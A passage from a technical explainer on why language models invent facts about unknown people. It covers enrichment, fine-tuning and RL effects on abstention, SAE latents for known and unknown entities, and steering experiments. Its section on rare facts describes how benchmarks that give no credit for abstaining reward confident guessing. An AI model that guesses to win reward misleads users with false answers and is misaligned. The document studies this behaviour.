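$$q_i = \frac{e^{b_i + s_i}}{\sum_j e^{b_j + s_j}}$$

Let $b_i = \log p_i$, so that the question alone reproduces the frequencies in the footballer example. For a known violinist, enrichment might add 4 to the score of "violinist", one of the jobs with 5%, which raises its probability to 74%. If enrichment adds nothing, every $s_i$ is zero and the model still assigns 30% to "footballer" and 20% to "politician". The effect of a weak cue falls between these two cases. Setting $s_i = \log p(c \mid i)$ gives the formula for the woman's name above.

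The additive mechanism is a plausible explanation of templated confabulation, but Chughtai and colleagues did not test it on unknown names. They included only facts for which the correct answer was among the model's top ten tokens. In larger models, the attention heads that respond to the question also seemed to depend somewhat more on the name.

In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) sorted wrong answers by whether the true answer had appeared during enrichment. They counted it as present if at least one MLP's output at the last token of the name ranked it in the top 1% of the vocabulary. By this rule, enrichment had failed in 22% of Llama 2 7B's errors, 30% of Pythia 6.9B's and 67% of GPT-J's. In all other errors, the true answer was present but the later attention heads did not select it.

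An experiment by Yu and colleagues supported the distinction between failed enrichment and failed extraction. They added noise to the name until the model preferred the true answer, then exchanged activations between runs to find which parts caused the error. Early MLPs contributed most to the error when enrichment had failed, and late attention heads did when extraction had failed.

Failed extraction mostly occurs when the model has stored the relevant knowledge, so failed enrichment better matches confabulation about unknown names. However, the percentages depend heavily on the 1% rule. For Llama 2, the rule includes the top 320 tokens, and a common answer such as a large country could rank that high without any specific knowledge of the subject. The evidence on confidence is also unclear. Yu and colleagues write that the models were less certain after failed enrichment, but the average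 entropy they report is slightly lower in those cases (4.54 against 4.76), which indicates more certainty.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested instead whether the wrong answer depended on the name. They blocked attention to the name and measured how far the predicted probabilities moved. They called an error "associated" if the probabilities moved more than they did on average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. Saying that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city he has strong links to, would be an associated error, while saying that the little-known Brenda Johnston was born in Portland would be an unassociated one.

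In Llama 3 8B, 84% of the errors were unassociated, and the share of such errors rose steeply as names became more obscure. The table breaks down the model's responses for the least and most popular thirds of the range, with popularity measured by Wikipedia page views.

| Popularity of the subject | Correct | Associated error | Unassociated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest | 52% | 14% | 34% |

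These results fit the idea that the question largely determines the answer when the name is unfamiliar. But an "unassociated" error can still depend considerably on the name, because Cheang and colleagues set the cutoff at the average for correct answers.

Saynova and colleagues found such an influence in GPT-2 XL. When the model was guessing, meaning that its prediction changed with the wording, blocking attention to the name still lowered the probability of the predicted answer by about 40%, compared with about 80% for recalled facts. Recall depended most on MLPs in the middle layers at the last token of the name, whereas guesses depended most on late layers at the end of the prompt. Saynova and colleagues suggest that the late MLPs there promote a suitable answer from what the question and the name together make likely. This fits the simplified sum well if an unfamiliar name contributes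 weak cues in place of a fact.

### Learning the frequencies before the facts

In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues observed this kind of prediction develop during training. They created fictional people with six attributes, such as birthplace, university and employer, and generated many differently worded biographies of each person. They trained a small eight-layer model with 44 million parameters on these biographies. No attribute could be inferred from another, so the model could predict a person's attributes accurately only by learning about that person.

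They compared the model's loss with that of an ideal predictor that knows how common each value is but nothing about individuals. By the derivation above, the best possible loss for such a predictor is the entropy of the values. Training went through three phases:

1. The model quickly learned the overall frequencies, and its loss fell to the entropy.
2. The loss stayed at that level for a long time. The length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people.
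3. The model began to link individual names to their attributes, and its loss fell further.

During the plateau, the model developed the attention needed for recall. At first it attended mainly to the words that indicate which attribute comes next, and little to the name, but its attention to the name increased throughout the plateau. To test whether this shift mattered, Zucchet and colleagues trained a new model while forcing it to use attention patterns saved from an earlier run. The new model skipped the plateau when those patterns came from after the earlier run's plateau.

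More surprisingly, as soon as the model started to learn facts about individuals, it also started to give confident, incorrect answers about people who were not in the training data. It was less confident about them than about people it had seen, but its predictions no longer matched those of the ideal predictor without knowledge of individuals. In the example, it no longer gave "footballer" a 30% probability for every new name.

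Cross-entropy determines the best prediction only on average over the training data, which doesn't include a newly invented name, so the derivation can't fully explain how a model answers a question about one. A recall mechanism that has learned to retrieve something for each name in the data may also retrieve something for an invented name that resembles them. The answer could then be specific to that name rather than the most typical one.

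The effect may be stronger in this experiment than in ordinary pretraining. Zucchet and colleagues used a fixed population, so once the model had seen everyone in it, training no longer penalised overconfident guesses about unfamiliar people. Internet text keeps introducing new names, so training on it continues to penalise such guesses. The experiment doesn't show how far this penalty corrects the problem in large models.

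### How fine-tuning sets the default answer

Post-training can replace the default answer that a model learned in pretraining. The main experiment on this dates from early 2024. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed that a fine-tuned model treats an unfamiliar question as it learned to treat the unfamiliar questions in its fine-tuning data. If the model can't work out the answers to those, it can still reduce its loss with a "blind guess" that is the same for all of them:

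$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in \text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is the label of example $i$ and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. With cross-entropy, this is the earlier minimisation restricted to the unfamiliar examples, so the solution is again the frequency of each label among them.

Kang and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B with multiple-choice questions. They fine-tuned one copy on data in which the correct options were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. For another copy, they kept this even spread for familiar questions but labelled half the unfamiliar ones B and half C. Both copies favoured the correct letter on new questions that were familiar. As the questions became less familiar, the first copy's predictions approached an even split over the four letters, and the second copy's approached half B and half C.

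They then used open-ended trivia questions. As questions became less familiar, a model fine-tuned on correct answers to every question gave more wrong answers, while a model fine-tuned with "I don't know" as the label for unfamiliar questions gave that reply more often. In a control, the researchers assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels to random questions. The resulting model answered "I don't know" about equally often for familiar and unfamiliar questions, so the effect depended on which questions had the label, not just how many.

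Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. With a reward of 2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, a random guess among four options earns on average

$$0.25 \times 2 + 0.75 \times (-3) = -1.75$$

The model learned to guess on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also earned −3, and to abstain when abstaining earned 0. With a reward of 0 for abstaining, answering has the higher expected reward only if the chance of being right is above 60%, so abstaining would be better than calling an unknown person a footballer with a 30% chance of being right.

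Later experiments support parts of this account on newer models. In *MoRFI*, Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B on seven mixtures of questions, in which the share that the model could not already answer ranged from 0% to 100%. As this share rose, each model got more questions wrong in a separate test, and longer training made the effect worse. Gekhman and colleagues had found the same in 2024 with PaLM 2-M, a Google model. Neither study directly tests whether wrong answers follow the labels of unfamiliar examples, since both mainly measure accuracy.

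Part of the damage comes from losing facts the model had. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their small model on new people, its performance on the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Attention patterns remained stable, so they attribute the loss to overwritten memories in the MLPs. Dimakopoulos and colleagues suggest that in larger models, many of the facts are still there but harder to retrieve. Steering a single SAE latent recovered some of the lost accuracy, and a copy of the model fine-tuned on known facts also got 72–87% of the recovered facts right. The recovery was partial, so the larger models may also have lost some facts permanently.

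Kang and colleagues' account also requires that the model can tell unfamiliar questions from familiar ones. Wang and colleagues added "I don't know" examples to the fine-tuning data for their surname models. These models declined to answer questions about unknown people less often when surnames predicted the answers more strongly.

### Repetition before invention

When a model runs out of facts, whether it invents something plausible can depend on its size. Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024), in *From Loops to Oops*, asked older open models to continue numbered lists, some of which had no correct entries. One began "The following 25 manga were drawn by Haru Tanemura", an artist who does not exist. The Pythia models never declined to answer. Those with fewer than a billion parameters mostly repeated earlier entries, and about 15% of their answers were new inventions. In the larger Pythia models,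 over 30% of answers were new inventions.

Longer pretraining and instruction tuning shifted models in the same direction. After only 2–4 billion tokens of training, Pythia 6.9B mainly repeated itself, and with further training it produced more correct facts and more inventions. Between the repetition and invention stages, it produced degenerate text that reworded earlier items without adding anything. Within one long answer, the order was reversed, and models tended to start with correct facts, go on to invented ones and end in repetition. Sampling instead of greedy decoding reduced repetition but increased inventions.

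A plausible reason is that a model can invent a typical answer only if it has learned something about what is typical, whereas a model that has learned little about manga titles can still copy a line already in its context. If so, templated confabulation is partly a product of better training, because a model learns what kinds of answer fit a question long before it learns every individual fact.

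Each list had to contain 25 entries even when few or none existed, so the lists overstate how readily models invent entries. The finding that models never decline is also out of date. Even in this study, Llama 3 70B often stopped early or changed the subject, and in Karpathy's lecture ChatGPT did not recognise Orson Kovacs as a well-known person. Invented subjects are still a reasonable stand-in for obscure ones. *PhantomBench* (2026), a set of questions about concepts that do not exist, reports that models respond to these much as they do to rare real concepts.

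### Rare facts and the reward for guessing

Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech offer the most general argument about why models invent facts and why they continue to do so. One part is mathematical and covers pretraining, and the other covers how developers evaluate models.

The mathematical part starts from the observation that a language model can also serve as a test of whether a statement is valid. One accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. If no test can tell true statements from false ones, as with the birthdays of people who are missing from the training data, then the model must also generate false ones. Let $\text{err}$ be the probability that the model generates an error, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ the error rate of the test on an even mix of valid statements and random errors. Then

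$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

where $|\mathcal{V}|$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. For a birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and only two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so the fraction is tiny. The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration, which is the gap between how often the model produces statements above the threshold and how often the training data contain them.

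Pretraining tends to make the gap $\delta$ small, because a model with a large gap could lower its cross-entropy just by rescaling its probabilities. A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, but its $\delta$ is large because it gives that reply far more often than the training text does. Kalai and colleagues therefore argue that errors are inevitable only for base models that fit their data well. A question-answering program that looks up answers in a fixed list of facts and otherwise abstains would make no errors.

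For facts without any pattern, they estimate the error rate from the facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of the birthday statements in a corpus concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else in it, then roughly 20% of further statements would concern people who haven't come up yet. A base model should accordingly get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already connected the two rates, and the 2025 paper extends the result to prompts and abstention. With $N$ training examples and a share $\text{sr}$ of them seen once, the bound for birthdays is

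$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

The correction for $N$ is large in small samples. With 10,000 examples it is 0.90, so the bound is uninformative. With a million it is 0.12, and with 100 million it falls to 0.015, which leaves an error rate of about 18% if $\delta$ is close to zero.

The bound assumes that each answer is random and independent of the question, which is nearly true of birthdays but not of occupations. A model that calls every unknown person a footballer will be right 30% of the time in the example, and a good cue in the name can raise that rate considerably. Such patterns reduce the number of errors and make the remaining ones look more typical.

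Kalai and colleagues argue that these guesses can survive post-training because of how models are evaluated. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit.

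They propose that the instructions state a confidence target $t$, with a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is $p$, answering is worthwhile when

$$p - (1 - p)\frac{t}{1 - t} > 0, \quad \text{that is, when } p > t$$

At $t = 0.5$, the penalty is one point, and calling an unknown person a footballer earns $0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4$ on average, so the model should abstain. At $t = 0$, which is ordinary grading, the same guess earns 0.3.

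Ordinary grading also favours the most typical guess. A model that always says "footballer" scores 0.3, whereas one that samples jobs at their real frequencies scores 0.155. Training that rewarded accuracy alone would push the model towards one answer, even when the program samples its tokens. Invented answers would then be more repetitive than they are under cross-entropy training, although Kalai and colleagues do not test this.

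Their paper shows that the incentive exists, but not how much of the confabulation in current models it causes. The reinforcement-learning experiment by Kang and colleagues comes closer to a causal test, because changing only the reward for abstaining made the model abstain instead of guessing. However, that reward was applied during training, while benchmarks influence a model only indirectly, through what developers choose to optimise.

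In a December 2025 rebuttal, *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov argue that the transformer architecture itself is the cause. In their view, a transformer continues patterns of words and has no internal record of what it knows. It must always produce another token, so where its training data are sparse, it makes up plausible fiction. They say better grading could change the style of the output, but even a learned "I don't know" would be another pattern triggered by the context. Their evidence comes from their experiments with a "Licensing Oracle", an external program that checks claims against a structured database and forces the model to abstain if a claim fails. They report that it prevented all false answers.

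Kalai and colleagues also trace the errors to the statistics of pretraining, and blame grading mainly for their persistence. Changing the grading cannot supply a fact that the model never learned.

The claim that a transformer can't abstain without outside help is much weaker. "I don't know" is also a sequence of tokens, and Kang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to produce it mainly on unfamiliar questions. The response may well be a learned pattern, but that is enough if a lack of knowledge triggers it. The Licensing Oracle shows that an external check can prevent false answers within the scope of its database, but not that such a check is necessary. The main question is whether a model's activations differ between names it has facts about and names it doesn't, and researchers can examine that directly.

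## Internal features that mark a name as known or unknown

In small open models, activations differ depending on whether the model has facts about a name. The main evidence comes from Ferrando and colleagues (ICLR 2025), who searched the sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 for latents that fire mainly on known names or mainly on unknown ones. They then steered the chat version of the model with the best of these latents.

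### Sorting names by what the model can answer

The names came from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and covered four types of entity.

| Type | Number | Attributes tested |
|---|---|---|
| Basketball players | 7,487 | Birthplace, birth date, teams |
| Films | 10,895 | Director, screenwriter, release date, genre, duration, cast |
| Cities | 7,904 | Country, population, elevation, coordinates |
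| Songs | 8,448 | Artist, album, year, genre |

For each attribute, Ferrando and colleagues gave the base model an unfinished sentence, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", and compared the continuation with the database, allowing for small differences in spelling. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They discarded entities with exactly one right answer.

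Discarding this middle group limits the effect of lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows nothing about a player but has a 10% chance of guessing each of the three attributes correctly. It gets all three wrong 73% of the time, exactly one right 24% of the time, and two or more right 3% of the time. If a single right answer were enough, 27% of such players would count as known. The rule is less reliable for films because six attributes give the model more chances to guess. At 10% each, it would get at least two right for 11% of the films it knows nothing about.

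The opposite error is also possible, since a model may know things about an entity that none of the questions cover. Ferrando and colleagues accepted both errors because they wanted a reasonable separation rather than perfect labels. The rule also makes the task easier than it would be in practice, where many names fall into the discarded middle.

### Scoring the latents

For every entity, the researchers recorded the residual stream at the last token of the name and computed the strength of each latent in each layer's SAE. Let $f_{l,j}^{\text{known}}$ be the share of known entities on which latent $j$ in layer $l$ fires, and $f_{l,j}^{\text{unknown}}$ the share of unknown ones. The separation scores are

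$$s_{l,j}^{\text{unknown}} = f_{l,j}^{\text{unknown}} - f_{l,j}^{\text{known}}, \qquad s_{l,j}^{\text{known}} = f_{l,j}^{\text{known}} - f_{l,j}^{\text{unknown}}$$

A latent that fires on 70% of unknown names and 10% of known ones has an unknown score of 0.6. One that fires on every basketball player's name, known or unknown, scores zero. The score doesn't depend on how strongly a latent fires.

A high score on one type of entity could easily be misleading. The players that Gemma 2 knows are probably more recent and more famous than the others, so a latent for present-day basketball might separate them well without having anything to do with what the model knows. Such a latent would be of little use for cities or songs. Ferrando and colleagues therefore ranked each latent by its worst score across the four types $t$:

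$$\text{unknown entity latent} = \arg\max_{l,j} \; \min_t \; s_{l,j}^{\text{unknown},t}$$

They chose the known entity latent in the same way. For example, a latent that scores 0.8 on players, 0.7 on songs, 0.6 on cities and 0.05 on films ranks below one that scores 0.4 on all four. To keep only latents specific to names, they also excluded any that fired on more than 2% of random tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text.

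Taking the minimum removes cues that work for only one type, but cues shared by all four can remain. One such cue is how often a name appears in text, which will be higher for most known players, films, cities and songs than for unknown ones.

The search covered hundreds of thousands of latents, so some would separate the two classes partly by luck. The researchers guarded against this by using half of the entities to choose latents and reserving 40% for testing.

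### What the best latents respond to

In Gemma 2 2B, the scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 of 26 and then levelled off. The latents that worked across all four types were also in the middle layers. Of these, the top latent for known names is at layer 13 and the top one for unknown names is at layer 15.

Small changes to a name can decide whether the known or the unknown latent fires. The known latent fires on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", while the unknown latent fires on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The topic hardly changes within these pairs, so the latents seem to respond to the specific name.

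The latents perform less well on average than these examples suggest. On 800 entities held out from the search, Che and Li measured an AUROC of 0.874 for the known latent and 0.745 for the unknown one. This means that, given one known and one unknown name, the unknown latent ranks them in the wrong order about a quarter of the time.

Ferrando and colleagues also tested the top latents on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The table shows how often the latents fired.

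| Latent | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |
| Unknown | 53% | 55% | 76% |

The differences go in the expected direction in all three models. But in Gemma 2 2B, at least 41% of the titles activated neither latent, so the model doesn't necessarily know a song just because the unknown latent doesn't fire. Some of the titles may also have appeared in the training data, for instance as names of older songs.

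Ferrando and colleagues conclude that the predictability of a name's tokens can't alone explain the latents. This simpler explanation was plausible because the last word of a famous title is easy to predict from the words before it, whereas the last word of an obscure one usually isn't. Using a large sample of web text, they compared the strength of each latent on a token with the probability the model had given that token. In Gemma 2 2B, the correlation was 0.067 for the known latent and zero for the unknown one.

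For the known latent, this test is weaker than it looks. If a latent is treated as simply on or off and fires on a share $f$ of all tokens, its correlation with predictability is

$$r = d\sqrt{f(1-f)}$$

where $d$ is how much more predictable the tokens are when it fires, in standard deviations. The known latent fires on about 0.6% of tokens, so a difference of a full standard deviation would give a correlation of only 0.077. The observed 0.067 corresponds to a difference of almost 0.9 standard deviations. Some difference is to be expected even if the latent does register recognition, because familiar names are more predictable, but a low correlation can't decide between the two explanations.

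### Steering toward abstention

Ferrando and colleagues then turned the unfinished sentences into questions, such as "Who directed the movie 12 Angry Men?", and asked them of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They added a latent's direction at the last token of the name and at the tokens that follow the question. They counted abstentions by searching the answers for stock phrases, such as a statement that the model has no access to real-time information.

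Without steering, the model abstained on some of the 100 test questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the unknown latent made the model abstain on almost all of them, for every type of entity.

Searching for phrases overstates the effect, probably because an answer can contain one of the phrases and still make a factual claim. Che and Li repeated the experiment with 400 questions and had another model judge whether each response gave a substantive answer. By this measure, steering raised abstention from 33% to 79%, while the original phrase search would have put the steered rate at 92%. The increase was still large for every type of name, from 42 percentage points for songs to 52 for films.

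Strengthening the unknown latent also made the model abstain on a question about a famous player. Without steering, it correctly answered that LeBron James was born in Akron, Ohio. With steering, it replied that it could not provide personal details like birthplaces. This is only a single example, because the rates reported for Gemma 2 2B cover unknown entities. The rates for known entities come from Llama 3.1 8B, where the corresponding latent also increased abstention.

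The strength of the push matters a good deal. The table shows how Gemma 2 2B answered at several strengths when asked where Leo Barnhorst, a player unknown to the model, was born.

| Strength | Content of the answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | He was born in Berlin, Germany |
| 100 | He was born in Germany |
| 200 and 300 | The model has no access to details like birthplaces |
| 400 | The model found no information about a player of that name |
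| 500 | He is a professional soccer player |
| 600 | The model can't give details of his birthplace |
| 1,100 | An instruction to associate him with baseball |

"Berlin" looks like a guess based on the German surname, similar to the guesses older models made about Kye Ji-Su. The model started to abstain at 200, well below the 400 to 550 that the researchers used in their main experiment, but at 500 it invented an occupation. So a stronger push along the "unknown" direction doesn't always make the model more likely to abstain. Che and Li later found that the latent barely changes abstention when its strength stays within the natural range.

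### Steering toward invention

Steering in the opposite direction had a much smaller effect. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the known latent in Gemma 2 2B, the model abstained on unknown entities only slightly less often, so the Wilson Brown example from the first section is more dramatic than the average result. In that example, the steered model answered that Brown was a professional baseball player born on August 1, 1994. This is a typical invention, with an ordinary occupation for an athlete and an exact date that nothing in the question supports.

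Steering had similar but weaker effects in Gemma 2 9B. In Llama 3.1 8B, strengthening the top known latent did not reduce abstention.

Weight orthogonalisation gave a clearer result. Steering adds to the activations at a few tokens, but orthogonalisation permanently changes the model's weights so that no layer can write along a chosen direction. If $d$ is the direction, as a row vector of length 1, the researchers replace every weight matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream with

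$$W' = W - W d^\top d$$

This subtracts from each row of $W$ its component along $d$. Take the three-number example from the first section, with the direction $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$, and suppose that one row of a matrix is $(2, 1, 3)$. Its reading along the direction is 2.0, so the new row is

$$(2, 1, 3) - 2.0 \times (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (0.8, -0.6, 3)$$

which has a reading of zero.

After orthogonalisation against the unknown latent's direction, Gemma 2 2B abstained far less often on questions about unknown entities, and abstention also fell in Llama 3.1 8B. Ferrando and colleagues infer that the direction is crucial to abstention. This experiment supports that inference better than steering does, because it removes something the model normally computes instead of adding an unusually large vector. However, many computations may use the same direction, and orthogonalisation would disturb all of them.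 The researchers compared steering with ten random latents but reported no similar control for orthogonalisation.

They also tested whether the latents influence the model's answers about its own knowledge. They asked, "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown? Answer yes or no", substituting each entity's type and name, and compared the scores of "Yes" and "No". Gemma 2 2B favoured "Yes" even for unknown entities. The unknown latent lowered this preference on known names, and the known latent raised it slightly on unknown ones. The model's answers therefore didn't reliably show whether it knew a name, even though its activations partly distinguished known from unknown names.

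### Disrupted attention to the name

The latents also affect the recall of facts. In Gemma 2 2B, two attention heads in layers 18 and 20 help carry attributes from the name to the end of the prompt. They promote words such as "Clippers", "Raptors" and "NBA" for the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, and "Jamaican" and "reggae" for the song "Boombastic". Both heads attend more to the last token of a known name than to that of an unknown one.

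An attention head decides how much to attend to an earlier token by comparing two short vectors. The query $q$ comes from the position that is collecting information, here the end of the prompt. The key comes from the residual stream $r$ at the earlier token, here the end of the name. Leaving out a normalisation step, the attention score is

$$\frac{q \cdot (W_K r)}{\sqrt{m}}$$

where $W_K$ is a learned matrix and $m$ is the length of the two vectors. Adding $\alpha d$ to $r$ changes the score by

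$$\frac{\alpha \, q \cdot (W_K d)}{\sqrt{m}}$$

If $q \cdot (W_K d)$ is negative, the direction lowers attention to any name to which it is added.

Ferrando and colleagues suspected the latents act through the keys in this way, so they steered at the last token of the name and measured attention. The unknown latent reduced attention to known names, and the known latent increased attention to unknown ones. The effect was largest in the heads that extract attributes. For each model, they also compared the average change across later heads with the change from each of ten random latents. The table shows how many of the ten differences were statistically significant.

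| Model | Known latent raises attention | Unknown latent lowers attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The exception is the top unknown latent in Gemma 2 9B, but the second-best unknown latent in that model significantly reduced attention in nine comparisons. The latent with the best separation score therefore doesn't necessarily have the strongest effect on recall.

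These results suggest that failing to recognize a name could push a model toward typical answers. In the simplified sum from the previous section, less attention to the name would shrink the name's part of the score, so the answer would depend more on what is usual for that kind of question. The unknown latent could then favour abstention in a chat model and a typical guess in a base model. This remains a hypothesis, because Ferrando and colleagues measured attention and abstention but not how typical the invented answers were. Their experiment also doesn't establish that the latents cause the ordinary difference in attention between known and unknown names, since other information at the name could cause it too.

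### From the base model to the chat model

The Gemma 2 SAEs were trained on the base model's activations on pretraining text, and Ferrando and colleagues also chose their latents by testing the base model. The base model had not been trained to abstain, yet the same directions changed how often the chat model abstained. The researchers take this as evidence that pretraining had already produced a distinction between familiar and unfamiliar names, and that post-training connected it to abstention.

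This would help explain how Kang and colleagues could train a model to say "I don't know" mainly on unfamiliar questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku has a related circuit, in which features for known names suppress a default refusal.

Ferrando and colleagues interpret the latents as a possible form of self-knowledge, meaning that the model represents something about its own abilities. In an earlier version of the abstract, they wrote that their results show models "can have self-knowledge". In the final version, they wrote only that the results suggest models "might" have it. They add that the finding may be specific to recalling facts and doesn't imply other kinds of self-knowledge.

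The labels provide some support for this reading, because they depend on which questions Gemma 2 could answer. But a model can usually answer more questions about names that appeared more often in its training data, so a latent that registered only a name's familiarity would also score well. Later studies don't always base their labels on the model's own answers. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025), which is about removing knowledge of an entity from a model, uses the same kind of score to find recognition latents. Its example of a known entity is Harry Potter, and its example of an unknown one is the generated name Jaime Vasquez. Latents chosen from such a contrast may respond to whether a name is famous or made up, and don't necessarily track what a model has learned about a real but obscure person.

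A model can also recognise a name without knowing the answer to a particular question about it, so Ferrando and colleagues looked separately for latents that predict errors. They used Gemma 2B IT, a chat model from the generation before Gemma 2, excluded the questions on which it abstained, and read the activations just before the answer began. The best latent's activation distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, this latent activates on statements that something is undisclosed or uncertain, such as that the cause of a fire is still under investigation, so it probably represents missing information in general rather than gaps in the model's own knowledge specifically.

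### Larger models

All of the models in the original study have fewer than 10 billion parameters. Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, repeated the search in Qwen3.6-27B, a reasoning model, and found the same pattern. The best latent was again in the middle layers and had an AUROC of 0.814. A trained probe and a difference in means, neither of which requires an SAE, reached 0.887 and 0.859, but the sample was too small to establish that either is better than the latent.

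The steering effect did not carry over. Changing the single best latent did not affect how well abstention matched Qwen's knowledge. Removing 200 latents at once made the answers worse, raising wrong answers about known entities from 62% to 77% and reducing correct answers from 8% to zero. The 8% baseline is very low for entities that count as known, so we can infer little from the second result about how the model behaves when it can recall the facts.

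Ardoin and colleagues reached a result similar to the original study's using a different method. They built a dataset to isolate confabulation about unknown entities, extracted directions associated with it, and found that steering along these directions changes the model's behaviour.

### Other languages

Ferrando and colleagues worked only in English. *Entity-Recognition Feature Steering in Gemma 2 2B*, an informal post by Al-Qurashi, compares English with Arabic in the base model. Its features came from transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to reproduce an MLP's output from its input.

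Given "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model predicted "basketball" with 73% probability. For the made-up name Michael Batkin, its top prediction was "golf", at 12%, and "basketball" had 3.4%. Al-Qurashi found 4,697 features that were active for Jordan but not for Batkin, and boosted them in the Batkin prompt. The table shows the results in English and Arabic. The Arabic column gives the probability of the word for "ball".

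| Boost | English: "basketball" | Arabic: "ball" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% | 18.7% |
| 1× | 8.7% | 28.0% |
| 2× | 12.5% | 5.2% |

At 2×, "basketball" became the top English prediction, but at 5× it fell to 1.6%. In Arabic, the effect had already reversed at 2×, and at 3× the model's top prediction was a German word. Al-Qurashi suggests that Arabic features tolerate less interference, perhaps because the model was trained on less Arabic. The limit varied by entity, however. Boosting features from an Arabic prompt about the Eiffel Tower still worked at 2×. It made Dubai more likely, which is also the model's wrong answer for the real tower in Arabic.

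The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the post's title implies. Features that are active only for Jordan presumably include those for his sport, so boosting them transfers a fact about Jordan to Batkin. This can produce a false answer even if no feature represents recognition itself. The comparison between languages is also imperfect, because the made-up player is called Muhammad in the Arabic prompt and "ball" is the first word of the Arabic names for both football and basketball. The boosting experiment covered only three entities.

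Al-Qurashi's own controls are also evidence against the idea that a small set of features handles recognition. Removing all 4,697 features lowered the probability of "basketball" for Jordan by about 30 percentage points, but removing the same number of random features lowered it by almost as much. A set of 106 features was active for Jordan, Barack Obama and Albert Einstein but for none of the unknown names, and removing it lowered the probability by only 1.8 points. These tests measured recall in a base model, whereas the orthogonalisation tests measured abstention in a chat model, so both results can be right.

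Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025) compared a broader set of languages in *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*. They trained probes on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 to recognise questions with a false premise, such as "When did Google release ChatGPT?", then tested each probe in languages it had not seen in training. In the best-performing layer of Qwen2.5 7B, a probe trained on English was right on 89% of English questions and 79% of Khmer ones. Probes trained on languages with little training data, such as Khmer, transferred more evenly to the others. Across five languages, the activations for answerable questions and for questions about made-up entities also formed separate groups.

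The main probe measures something other than entity recognition, since a question with a false premise can be about two familiar names, like Google and ChatGPT. Still, the results suggest that signals about what a model can answer are partly shared between languages. Xiao and colleagues also report that models underuse these signals. When they warned Qwen2.5 7B that a question might have a false premise, its accuracy rose from 31% to 42% in English and from 20% to 44% in Vietnamese. But all of these questions had false premises, so a model that had become more likely to call any premise false would also have improved.

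## How a model comes to decline or to invent

The latents in Gemma 2 mark a name as known or unknown, but they don't show how the mark leads a model to decline or to invent an answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced some of the steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. In a conversation, the model's features for declining are on by default, and features for known names switch them off. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) studied three smaller open models and found signs of the opposite in one of them, Qwen3-1.7B, which seems to answer by default and to abstain mainly when a question is about a recent event.

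### A circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, a network with 30 million features that imitates the MLPs in all of the model's layers. They put these features in place of the MLPs and kept the attention patterns that Claude had produced on the same prompt. With attention fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features:

$$\text{input}_j = \sum_i a_i\, w_{ij} + e_j$$

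Here $a_i$ is the strength of an earlier feature, $w_{ij}$ is its connection to feature $j$ on this prompt, and $e_j$ covers constants and whatever the transcoder does not reproduce. Positive contributions promote feature $j$, and negative ones suppress it. An attribution graph shows the largest contributions as a network running from the words of the prompt to the next token. The researchers manually group features with related meanings.

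Their main example is Michael Batkin, an invented name that Al-Qurashi also used. Given "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" as plain text outside a conversation, Claude continued with "Pickleball". When a user asked for a one-word answer to which sport Batkin plays, Claude apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him.

The graph for the start of this apology contains two competing pathways. In one, features related to sport raise the scores of the names of sports. The other pathway leads to abstention and is stronger:

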